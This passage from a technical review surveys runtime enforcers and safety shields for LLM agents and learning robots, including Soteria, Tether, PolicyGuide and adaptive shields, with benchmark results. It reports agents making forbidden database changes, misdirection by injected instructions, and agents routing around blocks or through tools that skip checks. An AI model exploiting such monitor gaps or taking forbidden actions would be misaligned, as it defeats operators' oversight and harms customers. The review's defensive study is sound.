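He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. Most of the tasks came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and can change records in a database. No Soteria run violated a specification, which is unsurprising because its monitor enforces the same specifications that define a violation. With AgentSpec, 62% to 86% of airline tasks were free of violations, depending on the model. The success rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of airline tasks without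 a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. The cost per task rose from about 32 to 80 cents, because Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message.

The proofs alone did little to prevent violations. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent committed 13 violations on the 50 airline tasks when it followed unverified plans and 12 when it followed verified plans built from reusable parts. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations.

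*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling agents that run commands on a computer. A command's text may not show what the command will do, since one line can start a program that opens many files. The system therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records its calls to the operating system. From this record it infers abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all of them, the system makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

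In Tether, every file has a label such as "public" or "sensitive", and copying data also copies its label. Suppose an agent uploads a public report, copies a confidential inventory over the report and repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second, although the two commands are identical.

Programmers write the policy in Lean 4, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. They can state an invariant, for example that an agent never accesses the network after reading a sensitive file, and prove that the policy guarantees it. The same definition runs as the monitor, so nobody has to translate the proved policy into separate code. The proofs do not cover the conversion of operating-system calls into abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested that step on many generated inputs and list it, along with the operating system and the sandbox, among the parts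 users have to trust.

Tether's evaluation used recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless. Tether blocked all the harmful runs in scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes runs that depend on untraced parts of the system, such as databases and background programs, and harm that lies only in the meaning of the data.

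Tether tries a command out first, so it needs no model to predict the result. This works because a computer can discard changes to files. It would not work for a refund, because a shop cannot try one out on a copy of the customer's bank account.

### Language models as checkers

Some conditions are hard to check from a log of calls. For example, a policy may let an insured passenger cancel a flight for health reasons, but the passenger may give that reason only in the conversation. Several systems therefore let a language model judge whether a condition holds.

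ShieldAgent derives logical rules from policy documents and checks the agent's history against them, partly with ordinary code and partly with a language model. Palumbo and colleagues call its enforcement deterministic, while *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts it among safeguards that make probabilistic judgements. The two descriptions are compatible if the rules are fixed but some of their inputs come from a language model, in which case the result is only as reliable as those inputs.

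Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide represents the policy as a graph of required steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second language model reads the conversation, finds the first step the agent has not completed and tells the agent what to do next. PolicyGuide also intercepts database changes that the current step does not authorise, but only the first one after each customer message. If the second language model fails, the agent continues without it. Kang and colleagues therefore describe the system as advisory and claim no guarantee.

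It still helped considerably on long procedures. Kang and colleagues measured the share of τ²-bench tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent solved in all four of its attempts. The share rose from 19.3% to 61.4% on telecom support tasks, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, give instructions and verify the repair, in that order. It rose from 46.0% to 62.0% on airline tasks and hardly changed on retail tasks.

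Im's results suggest that relying on a language model's judgement is risky. Language models read the transcripts of 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and judged whether each run was acceptable. A small model approved all 11, even with the policy document in its prompt. The strongest model approved 6 without the policy. With the policy, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected 40 of 55 entirely correct runs. These models judged whole conversations afterwards, which may be harder than judging one well-defined condition.

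| Design | What it guarantees | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine, such as FORGE | A call that breaks a rule does not run | The rules, the recorded history, and that every call passes through the engine |
| Verified plan with a monitor (Soteria) | A call that breaks a specification does not run; a fully verified plan obeys the specifications on every path | The specifications, the tool descriptions and the monitor |
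| Proved policy (Tether) | The policy has the proved invariants; a command whose inferred effects break the policy changes nothing | The sandbox, the file labels, and the step from operating-system calls to abstract actions |
| Language model as checker (ShieldAgent, PolicyGuide) | Nothing that is independent of the model's judgement | The model, and the rules or steps derived from the policy |

### Whether blocking helps the agent finish

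*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that an enforcer made an agent more useful as well as safer on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's tools accept any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids, so an agent can wrongly cancel a ticket and fail the task without any error appearing. Of the failures of gpt-4o-mini, a small model, 78% were silent in this way.

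Reddy and colleagues added four deterministic gates, short programs that read the database and reject a forbidden change before it happens. Over 250 runs with gates and 250 without, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a replication with different random seeds and three times as many runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from tasks on which a gate blocked a change. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6% over the same number of runs, but Reddy and colleagues did not replicate that test.

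Nearly all of the improvement came from the gate that checks whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation. An audit found that all 161 of its blocks were correct. A gate for baggage rules made 42 blocks, and 40 of them stopped changes that the agent should have made, since a deterministic gate consistently enforces even a badly written rule.

In Im's experiment on the same benchmark, the complete set of three gates did not significantly reduce the rate of forbidden changes. The experiment covered 2,160 runs in the airline and retail settings, with two models, and compared a condition without gates to conditions in which the gates were added one after another. Without gates, the agent made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. In retail, the stronger model tended to make worse decisions with the gates than without them, although this difference could be due to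 chance.

The gates of Reddy and colleagues read the relevant database records and always blocked a call that failed the check, whereas Im's gate was a language model that read only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one retail run, the order's status began at character 950. The gate rejected a legitimate change five times because the status had been cut off, and the run ended without the change. Only the strictest of Im's three gate conditions blocked calls. The others recorded the objection or asked the agent to revise its call, and then let the call through.

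Im therefore did not test deterministic gates, and the null result does not refute the gain that Reddy and colleagues measured. Im also compared only 150 airline runs per model and condition, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Neither study found an improvement in retail, where many of the tools reject forbidden calls themselves and leave a gate little to prevent. Im did not repair the gate and rerun the experiment, so it remains unknown whether a language model with complete information would have done better.

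Other tests suggest that deterministic gates help if their rules are accurate. FORGE raised the average success of three stronger models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although one model did slightly worse on the airline tasks. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which compiles a policy into code. On airline tasks where the agent had to refuse a change, it raised single-attempt success from 86.5% to 96.9%, but where the agent had to make a permitted change, success fell from 43.3% to 21.2%.

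After a block, an agent still has to find a permitted way to finish its task. On one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept hitting the same gate and failed all five attempts. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which an enforcer blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that this finding rests on a single study.

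### What the logs leave out

A rule about the history works only if the history contains the relevant events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded runs from three agent-security benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules about time and data. They wrote five general rules like the refund example, such as "no payment without an earlier approval" and "no deletion without an earlier approval".

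On AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes attempts to misdirect the agent, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The false-alarm rate was high because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without an approval" flagged every payment. In the banking tasks, where legitimate payments are common, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. In the other two benchmarks, about 1% of records or fewer contained approvals. None of the three benchmarks recorded event times, so a rule such as "the customer must have consented within the last 24 hours" could not be tested.

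Some recordings identified the recipient of a payment, so a rule could flag only payments to recipients that never appeared in the earlier account records. For a GPT-4o agent on the banking tasks, this rule raised false alarms in 24% of harmless runs, compared with 44% for a rule that flagged every payment. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

The approvals are missing because of how the benchmarks are set up. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no chance to approve the agent's proposed actions. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs. The customer gives that permission in conversation rather than through a tool, so a rule engine needs some way to interpret the words before it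 can use them. A shop can avoid that step by giving the supervisor a button that writes the approval into the log.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event should carry twelve fields, including the time, the actor, the tool, the object, the recipient, an approval number, a session number and the state before and after the action. Recording them takes little work, because the program has this information when it makes the call. The gap they found is in benchmark recordings, and a live enforcer can keep its own log, as FORGE does. But the enforcer can log an approval only if the company's procedure requires somebody to give one.

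### No look-ahead

A rule engine blocks a call only if that call breaks a rule. It doesn't check what the agent will be able to do afterwards. At the crossing, an engine whose only rule is that the robots must not both enter would allow the third Go that the shield blocks, and A could then no longer stop.

The shop's agent can reach a similar dead end. Suppose a second rule requires the agent to pay each refund on the day it accepts the return. At 17:50 it accepts a return worth 250 euros, which no rule forbids, but the last supervisor left at 17:00. Paying the refund now breaks the first rule, and waiting until morning breaks the second. A shield with a model of the supervisors' hours would have stopped the agent from accepting the return. The engineers can add a rule requiring approval before the agent accepts an expensive return. But they have to foresee each dead end themselves, whereas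 a shield's program finds all the dead ends in its model by working backward from harmful states.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) draw the same contrast in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. Guardrail software for language models typically checks single inputs and outputs, while shields and similar methods from robotics constrain whole sequences of behaviour.

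An engine can also intervene too late if it checks only calls that change records, as many do. For example, a telecom agent may tell a customer to change a phone setting before it has diagnosed the fault. This breaks the required order, but the engine doesn't check it because sending a message doesn't change the company's database. Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the checker runs before every action that could be the first departure from that procedure.

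Soteria recovers some look-ahead, because Dafny checks all the paths of a plan before the agent makes the first call. It can also verify later duties, such as one specification's requirement that an agent read a file back after writing it. A monitor that checks single calls cannot force the agent to read the file, but Dafny can reject a plan that omits this step. The look-ahead is only as good as the tool descriptions. If the description of the approval tool omits that a supervisor may be absent, Dafny will accept a plan that ends in the shop's dead end.

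An agent may also leave its verified plan. In its normal mode, Soteria allows this as long as each call passes the monitor, but the look-ahead no longer covers what the agent does next. A strict mode permits only the calls in the plan, so it also blocks harmless calls outside it. If a customer who is cancelling one booking asks about another, the agent cannot look it up unless the plan includes that step.

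## Keeping a shield valid when conditions change

On a mopped aisle, the dry-floor shield still applies Brake at 1.1 m, too late for robot A to stop before the crossing. Over that distance, A's squared speed falls from 4 to 4 − 2 × 1 × 1.1 = 1.8, so A enters the crossing at about 1.3 m/s.

The shield makes the same error as the design-time check because both use a stopping distance of 1.0 m, which assumes a dry floor. To correct the error, engineers have to drop that assumption, and every method of doing so introduces another.

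### Planning for the worst floor

The simplest fix is to compute the shield for a wet floor, so that it permits Go at distance $d$ only if $d - 0.2 \geq 2.0$. If the aisle has decision points every 0.2 m beyond 1.5 m, A has to brake at 2.1 m. It then stops 0.1 m short of the crossing on a wet floor and 1.1 m short on a dry one. The dry-floor shield would have let it drive a metre further on a dry floor. The wet-floor shield also has no safe action at 1.5 m, where the robots in the example start, so the designers would have to release them further back or slow them down. At 1 m/s the wet stopping distance is only 0.5 m, but every trip takes twice as long.

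This shield has the full worst-case guarantee on both floors. The guarantee depends on a safety model that conservatively describes the system (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*). The new assumption is that this model includes every result an action can have. An oil spill that cuts braking to 0.5 m/s² makes the stopping distance 4.0 m, and the wet-floor shield fails on it just as the dry-floor shield fails on water.

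A cautious model also makes the agent run into the shield more often. A shield that steps in only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe region, or stuck there. Jin and colleagues' method therefore looks several steps ahead. If the agent's policy could become unsafe within the next $N$ steps, a program simulates many short runs from the current state, with the shield's corrections included, and updates a temporary copy of the agent's scores for each action. The agent then uses the updated scores to choose an action. In simulated grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path, and the method coped with differences between training and deployment without retraining. It reduces the problems a cautious model causes, but its safety proof still requires a safety model that covers the real conditions.

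### Checking the model against measurements

Engineers who don't want to restrict the agent every day as if the floor were wet can keep the dry-floor shield and add a runtime monitor to check that the floor behaves as modelled. They then have to decide what to measure and what they can conclude from a normal measurement. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, derives the check from the safety proof.

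The engineers first write the controller and the physics as one program, which mixes discrete decisions with differential equations, and prove that every run of it is safe. ModelPlex then produces an arithmetic test on two successive measurements, $x$ and $x^+$. The test passes if some run of the model leads from the first to the second. If $\alpha$ is one cycle of the model, the condition is

$$\langle \alpha \rangle\, (x = x^+),$$

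where $\langle \alpha \rangle$ means that at least one run of $\alpha$ ends in a state with the stated property. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a quantity that grows at the rate $x^2 + x$. A measurement of 2 followed by 3 fits the model. A measurement of 2 followed by anything smaller does not. While the test passes, the system's behaviour is behaviour that the proof covers, so it is safe.

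At the crossing, braking removes 0.2 m/s every 0.1 s under the dry-floor model, so the test for a braking robot is $v^+ = v - 0.2$. On the wet floor, the first 0.1 s of braking slows A only from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s, so the test fails.

Real brakes and sensors are never this exact, so the 2018 paper lets the physical effect of a command differ from the command by up to $\Delta$. This tolerance covers disturbances such as wheel slip, and the safety proof must hold for the whole range. Choosing $\Delta$ involves the same trade-off as before. Setting $\Delta = 1$ m/s² makes the proof for the crossing cover the wet floor, but the shield is then as cautious as the worst-case one, while a very small $\Delta$ makes the monitor raise an alarm at every harmless slip.

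The response to a failed test depends on what caused the failure. If the controller chose a bad action, a fallback can replace the action before it reaches the motors, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system then stays safe. If the physics has deviated from the model, the monitor can detect this only from its effects. For this case, they prove that a fallback would have kept the modelled system safe if it had stepped in when the deviation began. At the crossing, the deviation began when A braked at 1.1 m, and the only fallback is the braking already under way.

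In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) shielded a neural network that drives a simulated car behind another one. They proved that a car that follows a certain distance rule never hits the car ahead, however long the trip, even if the reaction time and braking force vary within limits. Their type of shield normally checks the environment in full and enforces the rule only while the environment behaves as modelled. In early experiments the simulator and the model disagreed so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most of the state space. They therefore replaced it with a weaker check, which tests only whether the current state lies in the region where braking is sufficient according to the model.

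In 1,000 runs, the front car made an emergency stop while the network's own car had the weakest braking the model allows. The network crashed 996 times without a shield and never with a shield that used the weaker check, which also raised its average reward from 5.44 to 16.47. This was a distribution shift for the network, which had rarely met a hard-braking front car during training, but the model already included hard braking ahead and weak brakes behind. The weaker check cannot detect a shift that lies outside the model. For the dry-floor robot, it would test whether A is at least 1.0 m from the crossing, and A passes that test at 1.5 m on a wet floor.

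A mismatch can come from errors in simulation or measurement even when the model is right. In tests of a second network, Prebet and colleagues found 221 cases in which the car crashed despite making an emergency stop, which the proof rules out. The simulator had computed the motion in steps that were too coarse, and the crashes disappeared with finer steps. An assumption monitor can raise the same kind of false alarm if its measurements are poor.

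Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Mitsch and Platzer switch to the fallback, whereas the shield that Prebet and colleagues started from stops enforcing and leaves the network in control. Leaving the network in control is hard to defend in a warehouse, because a robot on an unfamiliar floor would be driving without protection just after the model had proved unreliable.

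### Shields that start strict and loosen

An adaptive shield changes what it permits as measurements come in. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove safety once for a whole family of models, with the unknown quantities left as symbols. In their main example, a train must stop before a given point on the track. It commands an acceleration $u$, and its actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where nobody knows $\theta$ and $\varphi$ in advance. The shield works with a lower bound $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper bound $\bar{\varphi}$. If the strongest braking command is $b$, the train can count on a deceleration of $\underline{\theta} b - \bar{\varphi}$, and from speed $v$ it needs at most

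$$\frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta} b - \bar{\varphi})}$$

to stop. Measurements of the actual acceleration tighten the bounds, and the guaranteed stopping distance shrinks.

The same formula applies to the robots, with $\theta = 1$, $b = 2$ m/s² and a loss $\varphi$ of 0 on the dry floor and 1 m/s² on the wet one. The shield starts with $\bar{\varphi} = 1$ and a stopping distance of 2.0 m. If measurements reduce $\bar{\varphi}$ to 0.2, the distance falls to 4/3.6, or about 1.1 m. The proof also requires that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one, so new measurements can't leave the robot without a safe action.

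The guarantee is probabilistic, since noisy measurements occasionally produce a wrong bound. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation, and that $\theta$ and $\varphi$ stay constant. The assumption of constant parameters matters most here. If the robot learns in the morning that the floor is dry and somebody mops it at noon, the shield keeps using the bound of 0.2 and makes the original mistake.

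Feng and colleagues also treat quantities that vary along the track, such as the slope. They assume that the quantity changes by at most $k$ per metre, so its current value is at most an earlier measurement plus $k$ times the distance from where it was taken. If the loss of braking on the warehouse floor can change by at most 0.1 m/s² per metre, and A measured no loss 5 m ago, then the loss at A's position is at most 0.5 m/s², ignoring noise. Even in the worst case A stops within 2.0 m, over which the loss can rise by another 0.2 m/s². A can therefore count on braking at 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of about 1.5 m. This works for a gentle slope, but at the edge of a mopped patch the loss jumps from 0 to 1 m/s² within a few centimetres, so the smoothness assumption fails for the hazard of concern in the warehouse.

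### Predicting from recent experience

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, have no proof about the physics. They deal with parameters such as friction or gravity, which often change from one run to the next and which the agent cannot observe directly. Before deployment they train a fixed set of functions $g_1, \dots, g_k$, and they predict the next state as a weighted sum

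$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

While the agent runs, a least-squares fit to recent transitions finds the weights $b_i$. These weights describe the current friction well enough for prediction, so the network needs no retraining. The shield draws several candidate actions from the agent's policy, predicts the result of each and discards those whose predicted result is too close to danger.

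The safety margin that determines how close is too close comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sorts past prediction errors and takes one near the top as the margin. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, it takes the 95th smallest. The next error then has at least a 95% probability of staying within the margin, provided it comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Errors collected on a dry floor don't provide this guarantee for the first metre of a wet one. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the margin, but it needs some errors from the wet floor before it helps.

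In simulated benchmarks the method led to fewer violations than competing methods, even for parameter values that were missing from training, and it added little computing time. Its theoretical result links the prediction error to the long-run average rate of violations, which is a much weaker guarantee than a worst-case shield provides. For example, a robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if 0.01% of them end in a violation, it averages 3.6 violations an hour. The method also assumes that the functions from training can express the new conditions.

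### When the rules change instead of the physics

Sometimes the floor stays the same but the forbidden places change, for example when somebody leaves a pallet in an aisle. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute one small shield in advance for every obstacle that might appear. When a robot's sensors detect some of these obstacles, a program combines the corresponding shields by keeping only the actions that all of them permit. This may leave some states without any action, for example where one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program deletes such states, then the actions that could lead to them, and repeats this until every remaining state has a permitted action.

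Covering every combination of 20 possible obstacles with separate shields would take more than a million shields, whereas this method needs 20. In tests, a robot using the method to explore unknown terrain never hit anything. Preparation took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing a new shield from scratch was up to 5 times slower.

At 2 m/s, a robot travels several metres in a few seconds, and a new obstacle might come into view too late to avoid. Corsi and colleagues address both problems by treating everything the robot cannot yet see as unsafe. The current shield therefore ensures that the robot can always stay within the area it has already seen, and it remains active until the program finds a new shield that covers the robot's position. This worst-case guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still and belong to the prepared set, and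 that the model of the robot's motion is correct. On a wet floor, for example, the combined shields would all use the same wrong stopping distance.

The handover rule is still useful for the wet floor. A designer could assume that every stretch of floor is wet until the robot has tested it. The shield would then begin with 2.0 m and permit more only where it has evidence that the floor is dry.

### Learning the probabilities

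Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that is still learning its task and a shield whose designers know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each one is. During training, a program counts the outcomes and, in the standard version, computes a range for each probability. From these ranges it computes a shield with a risk limit like those operators set for other probabilistic shields. Suppose the limit is 20% and the data place an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic one uses the lower figure and permits it. More data narrow the range, and the program computes a new shield every 1,000 training episodes.

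The adaptive shield was tested on five small simulated tasks, with 100 repetitions of each setting. In one, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 4.5% with a shield that used the true probabilities and 3.9% with the adaptive shield. Average reward fell from 30.35 without a shield to 19.86 with the true-probability shield and 8.27 with the adaptive shield. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one, on which it may slip at any of the next 100 steps. The adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes from 40.1% to none when it looked at least 100 steps ahead, but had no effect when it looked ahead 75 steps or fewer.

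The method did not help everywhere. In an aircraft task, where another plane changes altitude at random, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the adaptive shield and 7.3% without a shield. The agent had settled early on an imperfect route. The shield had good data about that route but poor data about all the others, so it rated the others as riskier and kept the agent on the first one. To keep the agent from getting stuck this way, the training algorithm takes a random action 5% of the time, including actions that the shield would block, so the shield doesn't guarantee safety during training.

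More importantly for a wet floor, the method assumes that the environment it is learning stays the same, and it cannot detect a change. Suppose a robot has braked 1,000 times on a dry floor without overrunning, and then overruns on all of its first 100 attempts on a wet one. The method would estimate the frequency of an overrun as 100/1,100, or about 9%, even though every attempt on the wet floor has failed. With more dry-floor data, the estimate would stay wrong for longer.

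### Alarms that allow for chance

In a random environment, one bad measurement proves little, so a monitor has to collect evidence. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a fixed number of observations. If engineers repeat it after every step and stop at the first significant result, they get far more false alarms than the test's stated error rate implies. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that avoids this problem.

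A barrier certificate for a random system is a function $\beta$ of the state that works as a danger score. It is never negative, it is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If a system starts in state $x_0$, these conditions imply that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most $\beta(x_0)$. Neural networks can learn such functions from data, but the last condition may then be false, or become false when conditions change. The monitor tests that condition on the actual run. With $\delta_s$ for the change in $\beta$ at step $s$, it computes

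$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 + \lambda_{s-1}\, \delta_s)$$

and raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

The formula gives the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets at each step that the danger score will rise. The stake $\lambda_{s-1} \geq 0$ may depend only on earlier steps and is small enough that the gambler never goes into debt. If the certificate is valid, the bets do not favor the gambler, and the probability of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ euros is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler reaches 10 euros, and the probability of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often the total is checked.

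The monitor does not need a model of the physics, but it does need accurate observations of the system's state. Its guarantee covers only false alarms, so it may detect an invalid certificate too late or not at all. An alarm also does not mean that the system will become unsafe. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues disturbed a system from step 100 onward. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, and none of these runs became unsafe. In another, where the certificate was wrong from the start, 43% of the runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

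Another test used a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm performed three tasks, such as putting a bottle on a rack. The six faults tested included rotating the arm's commands by 180° and pushing its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. When an alarm went off, the brakes locked the joints.

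Cao and colleagues also varied the threshold over time. A lower threshold at the start gives earlier alarms, but it raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. The results cover 180 runs with faults:

| Alarm threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No stop at the alarm | 83 | 12 |
| Low at first, then rising | 19 | 10 |
| Constant | 40 | 10 |
| High at first, then falling | 65 | 12 |

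None of the 30 fault-free runs triggered an alarm at any of the three thresholds. Stopping protects the arm but does not get the bottle onto the rack. Cao and colleagues therefore used data from further faulty runs to correct the network's commands. With this correction, the arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace only once. However, such a correction is an agent update and can invalidate other guarantees.

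### How early the alarm has to come

Most of the 19 remaining failures happened because the arm moved too fast for the monitor. Under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. The fallback, locking the joints, stops this arm almost at once, but a robot that keeps moving under its own momentum would need an earlier warning.

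An alarm helps only if it comes while a safe action remains. If a robot at speed $v$ needs time $t$ to learn that the floor is wet, and can then brake at $b$, it has to begin learning at a distance of at least

$$d = v t + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

from the crossing. With $v = 2$ m/s and $b = 1$ m/s², this is $2t + 2.0$ m. Even with a perfect sensor and no delay, A must know that the floor is wet when it is still 2.0 m away. Because A decides only every 0.2 m, its last useful decision comes at 2.1 m.

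Statistical evidence takes longer. Suppose a noisy sensor reports on the floor every 0.1 s, and each report on a wet floor multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2. Reaching ten euros takes 13 reports, during which A covers 2.6 m, so monitoring has to start 4.6 m from the crossing. The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so limiting false alarms over many runs delays the warning further. If A makes 1,000 trips a day and its operator wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm that day, the limit for each trip is only 0.005%. The gambler then needs 20,000 euros, which takes 55 reports and 11 m, so monitoring has to start 13 m away.

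A monitor that learns the floor's condition from braking has a further problem. The dry-floor shield first brakes 1.1 m from the crossing, which is 0.9 m too late to stop on a wet floor, however good the monitor's statistics are. The engineers could add a short brake test farther back. In 0.1 s, braking slows A from 2.0 m/s to 1.8 m/s on a dry floor and to 1.9 m/s on a wet one. If A begins the test at least 2.0 m from the crossing, reads the result without delay and keeps braking when the floor is wet, it stops in time, because the test is the first part of the stop. The example would need a new action for this, since its Brake action commits the robot to a full stop. The speed sensor would also have to distinguish 1.8 from 1.9 m/s in a single reading.

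A warning that reaches a robot less than 2.0 m from the crossing can only reduce the damage. If A learns about the water at 1.5 m and brakes at once, it enters the crossing at 1 m/s instead of 1.3 m/s. The robots in the example start at 1.5 m, so nothing they measure on the way can prevent the collision. They need the information before they set off, from a floor sensor, the cleaner or another robot that has just braked in the same aisle. An operator could then switch every robot to the wet-floor shield and a lower speed until the floor is dry. Whether somebody should have foreseen the need for this procedure matters later in deciding who is responsible for the collision. If warnings come only from other robots' braking, the first robot to reach the wet floor still gets none.

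## Keeping a shield valid when the agent is updated

Learned agents probably change more often than warehouse floors, because developers retrain them, fine-tune them or replace them with a provider's next version. A proof about the network itself covers one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it after every agent update. The main attraction of worst-case shields is that they avoid this, because engineers can compute their tables without the network. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) state a theorem that every policy that chooses only permitted actions is safe. Robot A can therefore receive a new network overnight, and the shield will still apply Brake at 1.1 m.

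Some experiments have replaced the agent and kept the same enforcer. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, replaced a scripted planner with a small language model and changed nothing else. When an injected instruction misdirected the language model, the agent reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without enforcement and in none of 12 with it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that worked unchanged with a human operator, a weak robot policy and a strong one. It cut the weak policy's violations by 63.6% and rarely interfered with the strong policy. Because the filter relies on a learned model, it reduces violations but doesn't rule them out.

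### What the proof assumes about the agent

The theorem holds only if the environment model includes everything that can really happen. If $P$ gives the real transition probabilities and $P'$ those in the model, Carr and colleagues require

$$P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P'(s' \mid s,a) > 0 .$$

The shield's proof can fail if the environment model omits even one transition that really occurs. The proof still holds if the model includes transitions that never occur, or if all its probabilities are wrong. An agent update can introduce a transition that the model omits, because the model also describes the robot's body, including how far the Go action moves it and how long it needs to stop.

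Suppose version 2 of robot A drives at 3 m/s and starts 2.9 m from the crossing. On a dry floor it needs 9/4 = 2.25 m to stop, and each Go now moves it 0.3 m. The old shield uses only the distance and permits Go down to 1.2 m, so it permits Go at 2.9, 2.6, 2.3, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.4 m and applies Brake at 1.1 m. Over that last 1.1 m the squared speed falls from 9 to 9 − 4 × 1.1 = 4.6, so A enters the crossing at about 2.1 m/s, which is faster than version 1 ever drove.

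A shield that also tracks the speed $v$ permits Go at distance $d$ only if

$$d - 0.1\,v \;\geq\; \frac{v^2}{4} .$$

At 2 m/s this rule is the same as the old one. At 3 m/s it lets A keep going only if A is at least 2.55 m from the crossing. A may therefore continue at 2.9 m and 2.6 m but has to brake at 2.3 m, and it stops 0.05 m short of the crossing. This shield covers both versions, and any later version that has equally good brakes and a speed listed in the table.

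Neither shield helps if version 2 starts at 1.5 m, like the robots in the original example. Even if it brakes at once, it enters the crossing at 1.7 m/s.

Designers could instead keep the old shield and add a speed limiter, outside the network, that holds A at 2 m/s. Retraining could not then break the assumption about speed, but the benefit of a faster robot would be lost.

A table that tracks speed may still have no entry for 3 m/s. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) suggests a cautious way to fill such gaps when the shield's model comes from data. After training, the program adds an artificial state that counts as a violation and assumes that every insufficiently explored action can lead there, so the shield blocks those actions. Doing this during training would prevent the agent from exploring at all. The shield has to block robot A before it reaches 3 m/s, because the table does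 not show where a robot already at that speed can still stop.

### New tools, neighbours and old thresholds

Updates to a language-model agent often add tools. The shop's refund rule checks only calls to the refund tool, so it would not cover new tools that let version 2 issue gift vouchers or lower the price of a past order.

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found such gaps in their own system, which simulates an agent that plans medical evacuations. One rule is meant to keep casualty records away from unapproved partners. The rule was correct, but three tools could place a record without passing the check, so the agent could copy a record to a forbidden computer. The researchers then wrote a test that makes every record-placing tool try to put a record somewhere forbidden. The test passes only if the enforcer refuses each attempt. Engineers could rerun a test like this whenever an update adds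 or changes a tool.

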